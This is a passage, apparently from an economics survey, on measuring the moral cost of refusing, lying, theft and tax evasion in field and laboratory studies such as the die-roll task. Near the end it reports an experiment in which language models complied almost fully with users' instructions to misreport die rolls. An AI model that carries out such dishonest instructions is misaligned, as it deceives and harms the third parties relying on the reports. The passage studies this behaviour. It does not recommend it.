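In the model, every dollar adds the same utility. Suppose instead that utility is the square root of what a dictator earns in the game. Going from nothing to $5 then adds 2.24 units, while going from $5 to $10 adds 0.93. The same moral cost would have a different dollar price in each case, and fitting a single price to both would give an estimate in between. As in the red-light task, small stakes give only a lower limit on the moral cost for people whose cost is high.

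**Disagreement about the norm.** Ratings of opting out averaged −0.07 but varied widely. At $2.83 a point, a dictator who thinks others would rate it −1 bears a cost of $5.29 for opting out instead of splitting, so she splits. One who thinks they would rate it ⅓ bears a cost of only $1.52 and opts out. If the model uses the average rating, it assigns both dictators the same cost and counts the difference in their behaviour as noise. This may not matter much in the games Bašić and Verrina studied, where replacing each person's own belief about the social norm with the average left the main results unchanged.

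**Differing sensitivities.** When people differ in their moral costs, a single γ may describe none of them. Suppose half of dictators have no moral cost and half have a moral cost of $12. If breaking the norm pays $5, half of them break it, and a model with one price estimates that price at $5. The same model predicts that most would break the norm for $10, but the share would still be half. Economists can instead let the weights vary from person to person, using what Hess and Train (2017) call a mixed logit. This works best when each person makes several choices, because with only one choice per dictator, unusual weights are hard to distinguish from unusual noise.

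The logit can mispredict choices when two options are nearly the same. Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, gives the example of commuters, half of whom take the train while the rest divide equally between red and blue buses. If the blue buses stop running, their passengers should switch to the red ones, leaving half of commuters on the train. The logit instead predicts that two-thirds will take the train, because it keeps the old odds of two to one between the train and the red bus. Similarly, for a dictator who cares only about money, leaving the game with $10 is nearly the same as staying and keeping $10. If the experimenter removes the option to leave, she will stay and keep the $10, but the logit predicts that some people like her will split the money equally.

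**Raters who differ from choosers.** In their 2008 working paper, Krupka and Weber note that their definition of a norm assumes that raters and choosers come from one homogeneous population. But the dictators in List's experiment were students in Maryland, while the ratings for that game came from Michigan. If the Maryland students saw only half as large a difference in appropriateness between giving nothing and splitting equally as the Michigan raters did, the money they gave up would be the price of half as many rating points, and the estimate would rise from $2.67 to $5.34, close to the other two. Choices alone cannot show whether the Maryland students cared less about the norm or saw less of a violation.

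## Estimating the cost outside the laboratory

The students in the dictator games knew that researchers had set up the choice, and most could not opt out. Outside the laboratory, people can often avoid a moral choice, for instance by not answering the door. Economists can infer how much a person dislikes the choice from what she gives up to avoid it. They can also study rules that nobody enforces, such as the German church tax mentioned earlier. In both cases, it is easier to show that a moral cost exists than to estimate it in dollars.

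### Hiding from a fundraiser

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, asked whether people give to door-to-door fundraisers because they like giving or because they dislike saying no. In 2008, solicitors visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting either for a well-liked local children's hospital or for an unfamiliar out-of-state centre that studies hurricanes. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier giving the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

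A flyer should lead people who enjoy giving to be at home and people who dread refusing to be out. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by about a tenth, and the flyer with the box by about a quarter. The plain flyer did not change how many households gave, but the box reduced the number by 28% for the hospital and about 40% for the hurricane centre. Nearly all of the lost gifts were $10 or less.

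To put a price on refusing, DellaVigna and colleagues write the utility of a person who opens the door and gives g dollars as

U = W − g + av(g) − C(1 − g/10)

where W is her wealth and av(g) is her satisfaction from giving. C is the social pressure cost of giving nothing. It shrinks as the gift grows and disappears at $10. A person who is out when the solicitor calls does not bear it.

Avoiding the door also takes some effort, which the model assumes rises with the square of the change in her chance of answering. Someone who would refuse to give therefore answers with probability

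h = h₀ − ηC

where h₀ is her usual chance of answering and η is how much that chance changes per dollar. The flyers alone reveal little more than the product ηC, because people may hide either because refusing is very unpleasant or because hiding is easy.

DellaVigna and colleagues separated the two with a second experiment, in which surveyors offered 11,900 households $0, $5 or $10 to answer questions. Among households warned by flyer of a five-minute survey, 38.5% opened the door when the survey was unpaid and 44.3% when it paid $10. The increase is about half a percentage point per dollar, but many households had not noticed the flyer or would have refused the survey anyway. After allowing for these households, η is about four percentage points per dollar.

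The estimated cost of refusing is $3.75 for the hospital (standard error $0.58) and $1.44 for the hurricane centre ($0.78). A cost of $3.75 makes a person who noticed the flyer and would refuse 15 percentage points less likely to answer the door. Only about a third of households noticed the flyer, so would-be refusers are on average about five points less likely to answer. Under other assumptions about how altruism varies between people, the estimated cost for the hospital ranges from $2.42 to $5.00.

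Large gifts did not fall, as they should have if the flyer had made the charity look worse. People might also have avoided the door because they dislike interruptions. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that someone who wants to give but dislikes solicitors could have sent a cheque or given online, and only one household did. That reply doesn't cover people who never wanted to give, and they estimate that about three-quarters of households felt no altruism towards either charity. Such people would avoid the door and send nothing whether they dreaded refusing or disliked being interrupted.

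An interruption is equally annoying whichever charity it is for, so comparing the charities gives some evidence of whether the $3.75 includes ordinary nuisance. The plain flyer reduced door-opening by 4.0 points for the hospital and 3.7 for the hurricane centre. The estimated model, in which refusing the centre has a lower cost, predicts falls of about 3.8 and 1.5 points. The similar observed falls suggest that the $3.75 does include some nuisance, although the 3.7 estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

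### The effect on the households

The same estimates imply that the visits left the average household worse off. If everyone who opened the door to the hospital's solicitor had refused, the average loss across all households, including those not at home, would have been 41% of $3.75, or $1.55. Willing donors gain from giving, which reduces the average loss to $1.10 per household contacted. For the hurricane centre, the estimated loss is $0.44, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no loss.

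The hospital raised $0.72 per household, or $0.24 after paying the solicitors, so each net dollar would have to do more than $4.50 of good to make up for the households' losses. The hurricane centre's campaign did not cover its wages. About half of the donors would have preferred no visit, even though roughly three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure. Both can be true because some people who would happily have given $2 felt obliged to give $5.

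Offering households the opt-out box would roughly halve their loss, to $0.56, and slightly raise the hospital's net income, to $0.29 per household, because solicitors could skip the houses that opted out. All these figures treat the discomfort of refusing as a real loss of welfare, but whether it is one is a separate question.

### Paying people to change their answer

The same three economists and Gautam Rao returned to the Chicago suburbs in 2011 to study a different cost. In *Voting to Tell Others*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2016) suggest that people vote partly because others will ask whether they did. Someone who didn't vote must then either admit it or lie. The researchers used official records to pick 13,197 households in which either all or none of the registered voters had voted in the 2010 congressional election. Surveyors who did not know which households had voted then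 asked residents whether they had.

Some of the flyers mentioned that the survey would be about voting. When the flyer had no box to tick, this lowered the share of non-voting households that opened the door by about a fifth, or six percentage points. Offering voters $10 for a survey raised the share who opened the door by about the same amount.

The surveyors also gave half of the respondents an incentive to say that they had not voted. For some, that answer would shorten a ten-minute survey by eight minutes, and for others it would earn an extra $5 for one more minute of questions. The incentive rewarded non-voters for honesty and voters for lying. Among 597 non-voters, the share who falsely claimed to have voted fell from 47% to 35%. Among 1,136 voters, the share who denied having voted rose only from 12% to 15%, which could be due to chance.

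These responses help separate the cost of lying, L, from the value of looking like a voter, R. A non-voter who admits the truth gives up R but avoids L, so she needs a payment of R − L to admit it. A voter who denies having voted gives up R and bears L, so she needs R + L. If R and L are the same for both people, the gap between their payments is 2L. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that R averages $7.40 and L is $7.60 (standard error $1.20). The typical non-voter is therefore almost indifferent between lying and telling the truth, which is consistent with nearly half of non-voters lying. The typical voter would need $15 to deny having voted.

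The $15 figure depends on an assumed bell-shaped spread of image values, because no surveyor offered anyone $15 to lie. Voters probably care more about their image than non-voters do, which may be partly why they vote, so the model has to explain who votes as well as who lies. It assumes everyone has the same lying cost, but letting the cost vary between people leaves its average at about $8.

The estimate is more sensitive to assumptions that have little to do with lying. When DellaVigna and colleagues assumed that voters and non-voters value their time equally and have the same attitude to surveys, the estimated lying cost rose to $16.40 and the model fitted much worse. In an earlier version that did not model the decision to vote, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2014) could not estimate the lying cost and assumed a plausible range instead. An interview published by LSE (2013) gives a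 still earlier estimate of about $5.

They also estimated a lying cost of $7.00, close to the field estimate, from a laboratory experiment by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy. In that experiment, 517 students could send another player a false report of a die roll. But the students knew that the experimenter could see their lies, while the householders probably didn't know that the researchers had the voting records.

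A dislike of talking about politics could explain why non-voters avoided the survey, but not why $5 changed their answers. Errors in the records are a bigger problem, since even without a reward, 12% of people in "voting" households said they had not voted. Some may have been unregistered household members telling the truth. Assuming that a tenth of these respondents were non-voters gives similar estimates. The offer could also have changed how respondents saw a false answer, because a surveyor who pays more for a "no" may seem not to care whether it is true.

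A non-voter can always claim to have voted and bear the $7.60 cost of lying, so each time someone expects to be asked adds at most $7.60 to their motivation to vote. People reported being asked about the election five times on average. Over all those questions, the estimated value of being able to say truthfully that one voted is about $18 for voters and $13 for non-voters.

DellaVigna and colleagues tested this part of the model separately. Before two elections, they left flyers saying that researchers would come and ask about voting. Compared with flyers that simply reminded people to vote, these raised turnout by 1.3 percentage points in 2010 and 0.1 in 2012. The model predicts an increase of 0.3 points. Neither effect is statistically significant, so the test is weak.

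### Two prices for refusing a survey

The voting study also provides a check on the fundraising study, because both estimate the cost of refusing to answer a survey at the door. The estimate is $6.20 in the fundraising study, but only $1.60 for voters and $1.20 for non-voters in the voting study.

The two studies imply nearly the same amount of avoidance. In the fundraising study, a dollar changes a person's chance of answering by four percentage points, so a cost of $6.20 lowers it by about 25 points. In the voting study, a dollar changes that chance by 14 points for voters and 16 for non-voters, so the lower costs imply falls of about 22 and 19 points. The estimates differ in how costly it is for people to hide. The voting study estimates the effect of a dollar very imprecisely, and DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge in it that this effect is hard to separate from the cost of refusing.

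The estimated $3.75 cost of refusing the hospital has some independent support, because leaving out the survey data gives a similar figure. Without those data, the estimate comes mainly from the size of people's gifts, especially the cluster at exactly $10. It then depends on the assumption that pressure ends once a gift reaches $10, but some donors may give that amount simply because they have a $10 bill.

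### Returning a wallet with more money in it

In the fundraising and voting studies, the cost of a refusal or a lie does not depend on how much the person gains. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of a cost that grows with the gain. In 355 cities across 40 countries, research assistants handed 17,303 "lost" wallets to employees at the counters of banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places. Each assistant said he had found the wallet in the street, and left. The wallets were transparent and held a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

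Employees contacted the owner in 40% of cases when the wallet held no money and in 51% when it did. The share was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, some wallets held $94.15.

| Money in the wallet | Share reported in the three countries |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Few people expected this. Members of the public predicted that Americans would report 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of those with the most money. A group of 279 academic economists predicted a slight fall, from 69% to 66%.

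A fixed moral cost cannot explain the pattern, because it deters small thefts more easily than large ones. Cohn and colleagues instead propose two motives that strengthen as the sum grows. One is altruism towards the owner, and the other is "theft aversion", a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief.

Comparing wallets with and without a key showed that altruism plays a part. A key is valuable to the owner but useless to the finder, and employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had one. In a separate survey, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but a key made no reliable difference to this feeling.

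Cohn and colleagues do not put a dollar figure on theft aversion, but their model implies a lower limit for some people. If an employee counts each dollar the owner loses as 30 cents, the larger sum adds $80.70 to what she could keep and $24.21 to her concern for the owner. If she would keep the smaller sum but return the larger one, her theft aversion must have grown by more than the difference, $56.49.

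This calculation assumes that an employee who doesn't report the wallet keeps the money. But more than half of the empty wallets went unreported, although they offered almost nothing to steal, so many employees probably never wrote the email. In that case altruism alone could produce the result. Suppose an employee would pay $10 to avoid writing to the owner and counts each dollar of the owner's loss as 20 cents of her own. She ignores a wallet with $13.45, because she counts that loss as only $2.69, and reports one with $94.15, because she counts that loss as $18.83. She never considers taking the money, so theft aversion plays no role. The survey answers count against this explanation, but they concern an imagined wallet.

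Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Security cameras, the presence of other people and differences in state lost-property laws did not explain why money raised reporting. People did not expect a bigger reward for returning more money. The wallets the researchers collected still held over 98% of the cash, so employees were not reporting the wallets and keeping the money.

Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues (2022) later found that a country's reporting rate helps predict its economic development and government effectiveness, beyond what existing measures of social capital predict. This suggests that the wallet experiment measures something important, but that could as easily be how conscientious employees are in their jobs as how honest they are about money.

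### A tax that nobody enforced

Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016), in *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance*, studied a small local church tax that members of the Protestant church in part of Bavaria must by law pay. The tax rises with income from €5 to €100 a year. The church sends each member a letter, and the member works out the amount and transfers it. The church could check the payments against income tax records but had never done so. With no chance of an audit, Allingham and Sandmo's model predicts that no one pays.

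Dwenger and colleagues used tax records for almost 40,000 people to compare what each person owed with what they paid. About 20% paid at least the full amount, and most of the rest paid nothing. Some of those who paid might have wrongly feared an audit, so one version of the letter told people there would be none, but this made little difference.

Dwenger and colleagues do not report a money value for the moral cost of evading, but the amount of tax owed would put a limit on it. Someone who pays a €50 bill without fearing an audit has a moral cost of at least €50, and someone who leaves the same bill unpaid has a cost below €50. But the bill depends on income, so comparing people with different bills would require assuming that rich and poor members have the same moral costs in euros.

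He would also have to decide whether the cost is moral. The money mostly stays in the member's own parish, and the church encourages people to pay more than they owe, so some may just be donating. The main evidence against this is that many payments matched the exact amount due. Someone who pays only because she likes supporting the parish has no particular reason to choose that amount. Dwenger and colleagues attribute the exact payments to a sense of duty to obey the law, and argue that guilt or shame would have produced a different pattern. Alternatively, some members may treat the amount in the schedule as a suggested donation for their income.

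The experiment varied the letters. Threats of an audit strongly increased payments by evaders but had no reliable effect on people who had been paying in full or more. Moral appeals and information about other people's compliance had little effect on anyone. Offering recognition to those who complied led evaders to pay even less and donors to give even more, perhaps because it made the tax look voluntary.

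A related experiment, *Do norms on contribution behavior affect intrinsic motivation?* (2016), examined a levy that the Catholic Church in Germany collects as a donation although it is legally a tax. The effect of telling people that it was a tax also varied by type of contributor, so a legal duty doesn't seem to add the same moral cost for everyone.

### Costs of different things

The four studies measure costs of different acts, and only two of them give a price.

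| Study | What the cost is a cost of | Money value | How a person can avoid the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising | Refusing someone face to face | $3.75 or $1.44 | Give $10, or don't open the door |
| Voting | Telling a surveyor a lie | $7.60 | Tell the truth, or don't answer |
| Wallets | Seeing oneself as a thief | No estimate, but seems to grow with the sum | Return the wallet |
| Church tax | Paying less than the law requires | No estimate, but at least the tax due for those who pay | Pay the tax, or leave the church |

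The cost of refusing a fundraiser is the furthest from a moral cost in the strict sense. The hospital gets nothing whether a person says no or avoids answering the door, but in the model only saying no is costly. The $3.75 therefore measures the cost of refusing the solicitor in person, not the cost of failing to help sick children. The lying cost is closer to a moral cost because the model counts the wish to look like a voter separately, though some of the estimated cost may still be fear that the surveyor will notice the lie. Theft aversion and the duty to pay the church tax need no witness, so they are closest to guilt, but neither has a monetary estimate.

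A person's moral cost for one of these acts may be a poor predictor of her moral cost for another, as the weak link between behaviour in honesty games and tax evasion in Uruguay suggests. For example, someone might pay $3.75 to avoid a fundraiser but not be bothered by leaving a church tax unpaid.

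## Lying: separating the cost of the act from the wish to look honest

The lying cost estimated in the voting study may include some fear of being caught. Economists try to separate the dislike of lying itself from image concerns, or how much a person cares what she and others will conclude about her character. They use a laboratory task in which nobody can catch an individual liar.

### The die-roll task

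Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private, with no experimenter in the room, and report the result on a computer. Reporting a 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, worth about 80 US cents each, and reporting a 6 paid nothing. Only the first roll counted, but the instructions encouraged students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing was not evidence of the first roll.

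The experimenters can't tell from a single report whether someone lied, because anyone who claims 5 francs may have rolled a 5. But they can compare the whole group's reports with what a fair die would produce, which is each payoff a sixth of the time. Of 389 first-time participants, 35% claimed 5 francs, 27.2% claimed 4 and only 6.4% claimed nothing.

The 6.4% who reported the roll that paid nothing were presumably honest, since they had nothing to gain by lying. If honest people rolled each number equally often, they make up about 6 × 6.4% = 39% of the group. This estimate rests on 25 people, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 24% to 53%. By a similar calculation, at most 22% would always claim the maximum. There were also more claims of 4 francs than honest reports would produce, so some people lied without claiming the maximum.

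These partial lies are hard to explain with a lying cost alone. A person with a fixed cost either tells the truth or claims 5 francs. A person with a squared cost, like the one who padded her expense claim by five units, adds the same amount to any true payoff. If she adds 1 franc, she claims 4 only when the true payoff is 3, and if she adds 2, only when it is 2. Each of these payoffs comes up a sixth of the time, so no mixture of such people can produce more than a sixth of claims at 4 francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suggest that some liars claim 4 because it looks less suspicious than 5.

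If people limit their lies because they fear the experimenter's suspicion, they should claim more when the experimenter cannot know what they claimed. In one version of the experiment, participants took their winnings from an envelope of five coins, sealed the rest inside and dropped the envelope into a box by the door. Of these participants, 32.9% took 5 francs and 24.1% took 4, compared with 29.3% and 28.6% when the experimenter could trace the envelopes. Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

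Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi infer that people mainly want to look honest to themselves. This is slightly odd, because a person knows what she rolled. It makes more sense if she can obscure this from herself, for example by reporting her second roll as if it were her first. Modesty may also play a part, since five of 34 other students took less than the maximum when they could choose a payment from 0 to 5 francs without having to report a die roll.

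### How much people lie

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. To compare dice with coins, they put every report on a scale from −1 for the lowest-paying report to 1 for the highest, on which an honest group averages 0. The Zurich students averaged 3.52 francs, compared with 2.50 for an honest group, or 0.41 on this scale. The average across all the studies was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

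The average did not rise much above 0.5 in any country. Abeler and colleagues found that when people reported many coin tosses in a row, fewer than one in 20 claimed to have won every time.

Average reports changed little as the most a participant could gain from lying rose 500-fold, from a few cents to $50. A fixed dollar cost of lying, such as the $7.60 estimated in the voting study, would stop almost everyone from lying for 10 cents but far fewer people from lying for $50. Other differences in the high-stakes studies might have hidden an effect, but Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also found no clear change when they tripled the payoffs for half the people in the same sessions.

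"The Truth About Lies", a 2019 *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis of 558 studies, found that 52% of people lied in tasks with several possible outcomes, such as die rolls, but only 30% in tasks with two, such as coin tosses. In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) sharply criticised the meta-analysis for comparing unlike studies.

Joe and colleagues point out that 48 of the 163 results for two-outcome tasks came from a single paper, in which the reward for lying was a Lindt chocolate. Counting that paper once would raise the average from 30% to 35%. Another result, coded as 100% lying, covered only people who had chosen a game that made no sense unless they meant to cheat. A third was coded as 100% because none of 60 people reported the worst outcome, which about four would have reported if everyone had been honest. The meta-analysts accepted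 some of these corrections and recalculated the two rates as 50% and 30%. They agreed that only controlled experiments can show what causes the difference.

The same objection applies to the figure of 0.234, which would be different if researchers had happened to run other studies. It doesn't apply to experiments that randomly assign people to conditions. Abeler and colleagues ran several of these to find out why people tell the truth.

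### Three explanations and four tests

Abeler and colleagues compared many models, which fall into three broad families. In the first, people bear a direct cost for lying. In the second, they dislike being taken for liars. In the third, they compare themselves with others. They may feel less bad about lying if everyone else is lying, or they may dislike earning more or less than other people.

Abeler and colleagues ran four tests, with more than 1,600 participants, that help distinguish these families. They varied how often participants actually drew the high payoff, what participants believed others had reported, and whether the researchers could see the draw. They also checked whether anyone reported less than they had drawn.

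Changing how often people draw the high payoff gives the clearest evidence against a model with only a lying cost. Suppose participants draw a low or a high payoff. In such a model, a person who draws the low one compares the extra money from lying with her lying cost. Neither depends on how many others drew the high payoff, so the share of low drawers who lie should stay the same. But when Abeler and colleagues raised the share of true high draws from 10% to 60%, the share of low drawers who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points.

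A concern for reputation can explain this, because a high report is less suspicious when high draws are common. Suppose 30% of low drawers lie and everyone else is honest. If 10% of people draw the high payoff, the probability that a high report is a lie is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.37 = 0.73

If 60% draw it, the probability is

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.72 = 0.17

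A person who would pay $5 to avoid being taken for a liar with certainty has an image cost of $3.65 in the first case and 83 cents in the second. More people with low draws then lie, which makes high reports more suspicious again. But even if 60% of them lied, the probability that a high report is a lie would be 0.29, still far below 0.73.

Conformity could also explain this result. When more people actually draw the high payoff, more people report it, and a conformist might lie to join them. Abeler and colleagues therefore changed what participants believed about other people's reports without changing the true chances of a high payoff. This had little effect, which counts against conformity as the main explanation.

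The pattern of reports changed when the researchers could see the draw, as a concern for reputation predicts and a pure lying cost does not. An observer who sees the draw recognises every lie, so a liar can't make herself more credible by claiming less than the maximum. If she cares only about whether the observer thinks she is lying, she may as well claim the maximum. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, likewise found more partial lying when the experimenter could not see the outcome.

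Abeler and colleagues found no sign that people reported less than they had drawn, as some might if they disliked coming out ahead of others. They concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

### A fixed cost plus a cost of suspicion

Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), in *Disguising Lies*, worked out what happens when people have both motives. Let x be the payoff a person reports and q(x) the probability, in an observer's eyes, that this report is a lie. Her utility is

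x − hq(x) if she tells the truth

x − F − hq(x) if she lies

where F is her fixed cost of lying, which differs between people, and h is how much she dislikes being thought a liar. An honest person who reports 5 francs also bears the image cost, because the observer can't tell her from a liar.

Since F is the same for every lie, a liar chooses the report with the highest value of x − hq(x). If every liar claimed 5 francs, that report might become so suspicious that claiming 4 would be better. Liars therefore spread out until every report they use is equally attractive, so suspicion must rise by 1/h for each extra franc claimed.

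Suppose h = 4 francs in the Zurich task, and that 25% of claims of 4 francs and 50% of claims of 5 are lies. Both reports are then worth 3 francs before the lying cost, because 4 − 4 × 0.25 = 3 and 5 − 4 × 0.5 = 3. A person whose true payoff is 0 lies if her lying cost F is below 3. The threshold falls to 2 for a true payoff of 1, and to 1 for a true payoff of 2. At a true payoff of 3 she gains nothing by lying. People who rolled a 4 or a 5 tell the truth, since switching between those two reports would add a lying cost and bring no benefit.

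The last column of the table shows the resulting reports if 28% of people have a fixed cost below 1 franc, 44% below 2 and 61% below 3.

| Payoff claimed (francs) | If everyone were honest | Zurich students | Example with h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 27.2% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% |

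The example reproduces the mix of honest people, maximal liars and partial liars, and Khalmetski and Sliwka report a good fit for their own calibrated version. But the example produces too few claims of 4 francs, and changing h would not completely fix this. As long as a claim of 3 raises no suspicion, a liar can claim 3 francs at no image cost. She claims 4 only if the suspicion costs her no more than the extra franc, so q(4) can be at most 1/h. Since q(5) is higher by another 1/h, claims of 4 can be at most half as suspicious as claims of 5. In the Zurich data, about 39% of the 4s and 52% of the 5s were in excess of what an honest group would have produced.

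Sampling error may account for some of this gap, and mistaken beliefs may account for more. The model assumes that people judge correctly how suspicious each number looks. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what others had reported, 61% thought that fewer than a sixth had claimed 4 francs. Those people would have considered a claim of 4 francs less suspicious than it was.

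Experience moved people's claims closer to the pattern the model allows. Among 111 students who did the task a second time, 25% claimed 4 francs and 52% claimed 5. About 34% of the 4s and 68% of the 5s were then in excess of what honest reporting would produce, although 3s were still rarer than the model predicts. Lying also became more common, and the estimated share of honest people fell to 27%.

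### Which cost is at work

Higher lying costs and stronger image concerns both reduce the number of liars, but Khalmetski and Sliwka show that they have opposite effects on what the remaining liars report. If the lying cost F rises for everyone, fewer people lie, high reports become less suspicious, and the remaining liars concentrate on the highest numbers. If the image concern h rises, liars mind suspicion more and spread their reports over lower numbers. When h is very large, they use every number except zero, so an observer can trust only a report of zero. The range of false reports can therefore help to identify the lying cost, which the amount of lying can't do.

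Some differences in people's costs can't be detected from their choices. Suppose people also bear a cost of 20 cents for each franc they exaggerate. Khalmetski and Sliwka show that the predictions are the same as without this cost but with F and h both divided by 0.8. A person with F = 2, h = 4 and this added cost would behave exactly like someone with F = 2.50, h = 5 and no cost per franc.

The model also has trouble explaining how lying responds to higher stakes. If F and h are fixed amounts of money, more people should lie as payoffs rise, but the 90 studies do not show this. To match this result, both costs would have to grow at roughly the same rate as the payoffs, and the model does not explain why they would.

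Gneezy and colleagues also combine a lying cost with a concern for reputation, but place fewer restrictions than Khalmetski and Sliwka on how the lying cost depends on the size of the lie. Khalmetski and Sliwka's tighter assumptions lead to a single predicted distribution of reports. In their experiment, Gneezy and colleagues found that partial lying increased when the highest outcome became rarer. This fits both models, because a claim to have drawn a rare number looks more suspicious.

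Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), in *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, drop the direct lying cost. In their model, a person loses utility in proportion to how much she appears to have overclaimed. Suppose everyone loses 4 francs for each franc of apparent overclaiming. Nobody can overclaim by reporting zero, so that report has a utility of 0. If people make all six reports, the other five must also have a utility of 0, or nobody would choose the ones with lower utility. Observers must therefore believe that a claim of 4 francs is inflated by 1 franc on average and a claim of 5 by 1.25.

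This model can also produce honest people, maximal liars and partial liars. But in it a person's roll doesn't affect her report, so someone who rolled a 5 and someone who rolled a 6 are equally willing to claim 5 francs. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found a little evidence against this. Among 25 students who claimed 3 francs or less the second time they took part, first reports had been spread almost evenly over the six payoffs, as if the students had reported what they rolled.

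In all these models, an observer cares about whether a person lied or by how much. Fries (2024), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, adds that some lies carry more stigma than others because of what they reveal about a person's morals. This difference in stigma can also explain partial lying.

### Having a machine make the report

If people dislike telling a lie, they may find it easier to have someone or something else tell it for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with 597 people and ten die rolls, each paying 1 to 6 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

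| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule stating what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The 95% is far above the 39% estimated for Zurich, so the level of honesty clearly varies between versions of the task. The differences between the four groups are more informative, because Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random. Setting a dial differs from reporting a number, so they had to define honesty differently for each group, but the pattern was the same when they compared the numbers reported.

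Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions lower the moral cost because the participant never has to spell out the lie. They did not expect the drop from 95% to 75%. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has spelled out the lie, so she can't easily hide her intention from herself or anyone else. The drop therefore suggests that making a false report in person has its own cost. The further fall to 15% is harder to interpret, because turning a dial to "maximize profit" may protect a person's image, but it also isn't a false statement and so may remove the lying cost too.

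In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half of the participants delegated, whichever method they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, since vaguer methods should appeal to people who want to cheat at a low moral cost. Those who delegated were about as honest as the people assigned to the same method in the first experiment.

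The moral cost can also fall on whoever carries out an instruction to cheat. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a language model, and asked for about as much cheating from each. When told to cheat fully, many of the human agents reported honestly, although they would have earned more by complying. Three of the four models tested complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Adding an explicit ban on false reports to the instructions reduced the models' compliance, though usually not to zero.

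### Lying without deceiving

A false statement doesn't always mislead. If every seller adds 10% to the mileage a car can still do, and every buyer subtracts it, the sellers all lie but deceive nobody. An honest seller would then mislead her buyer, who would subtract the 10% anyway. In the Zurich task, an observer who knew the overall results and saw a claim of 5 francs should expect a true payoff of only about 3, even if that student had told the truth.

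Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, give each kind of wrong its own cost. In simplified notation, the sender's utility is

U = b − (c/2)(r − m)² − (e/2)(b − t)²

where r is what she says, m is the literally true statement, b is what the receiver comes to believe and t is what she believes herself. She benefits from a high b. The weight c sets her lying cost, which grows with the distance between her statement and the literal truth. The weight e sets her deception cost, which grows with the distance between the receiver's belief and her own. The deception cost is not an image concern, because it depends on what the receiver believes about the world and not on what he thinks of her.

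The two costs favour different statements when the literal truth is misleading. Suppose a job applicant believes her ability merits a grade of 70 but got 80 in a lucky exam. A lying cost keeps her statement close to 80, while a deception cost pushes her towards whatever statement will make the employer believe 70. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that higher lying costs therefore reduce exaggeration but make statements less informative. Higher deception costs make statements more informative but increase the average exaggeration, which the employer learns to discount.

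In their model, statements are perfectly informative even when the lying cost is close to zero, as long as it is positive. But halving the cost parameter c roughly doubles the average exaggeration and so roughly quadruples its square, so the sender's total cost roughly doubles. If c kept falling, she would eventually prefer to say nothing. The result also requires that her claims have no upper limit, so it does not carry over to reports of a six-sided die roll.

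*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to changing only the cost of lying. Pairs of participants played workers, each of whom was privately a "beginner" or an "expert", and both could do well by acting as experts whatever their true type. A third participant earned $5 if both workers' choices matched their true types, $3 if only one did and $1 if neither did. Some workers chose by typing "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", and others by typing "Option A" or "Option B". The payoffs and the harm to the third participant were the same in both groups, but only the first group could tell a literal lie.

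Workers chose the option that matched their true type more often when the alternative was an explicit lie. Neither the money nor concern for the third person's payoff can explain this, but the wish to look honest can. At the end of each round, everyone in the group saw what the others had chosen and earned, so a beginner who typed "I am an expert" could expect them to think worse of her than if she had typed "Option B".

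## Costs that depend on beliefs and on what people avoid knowing

An image concern depends on what other people conclude after an act, but a moral cost can also depend on what they expected beforehand. A diner who tips $2 may feel fine in a country where waiters expect nothing and guilty in one where they expect $8, although she gives the same amount in both.

### Guilt as a shortfall

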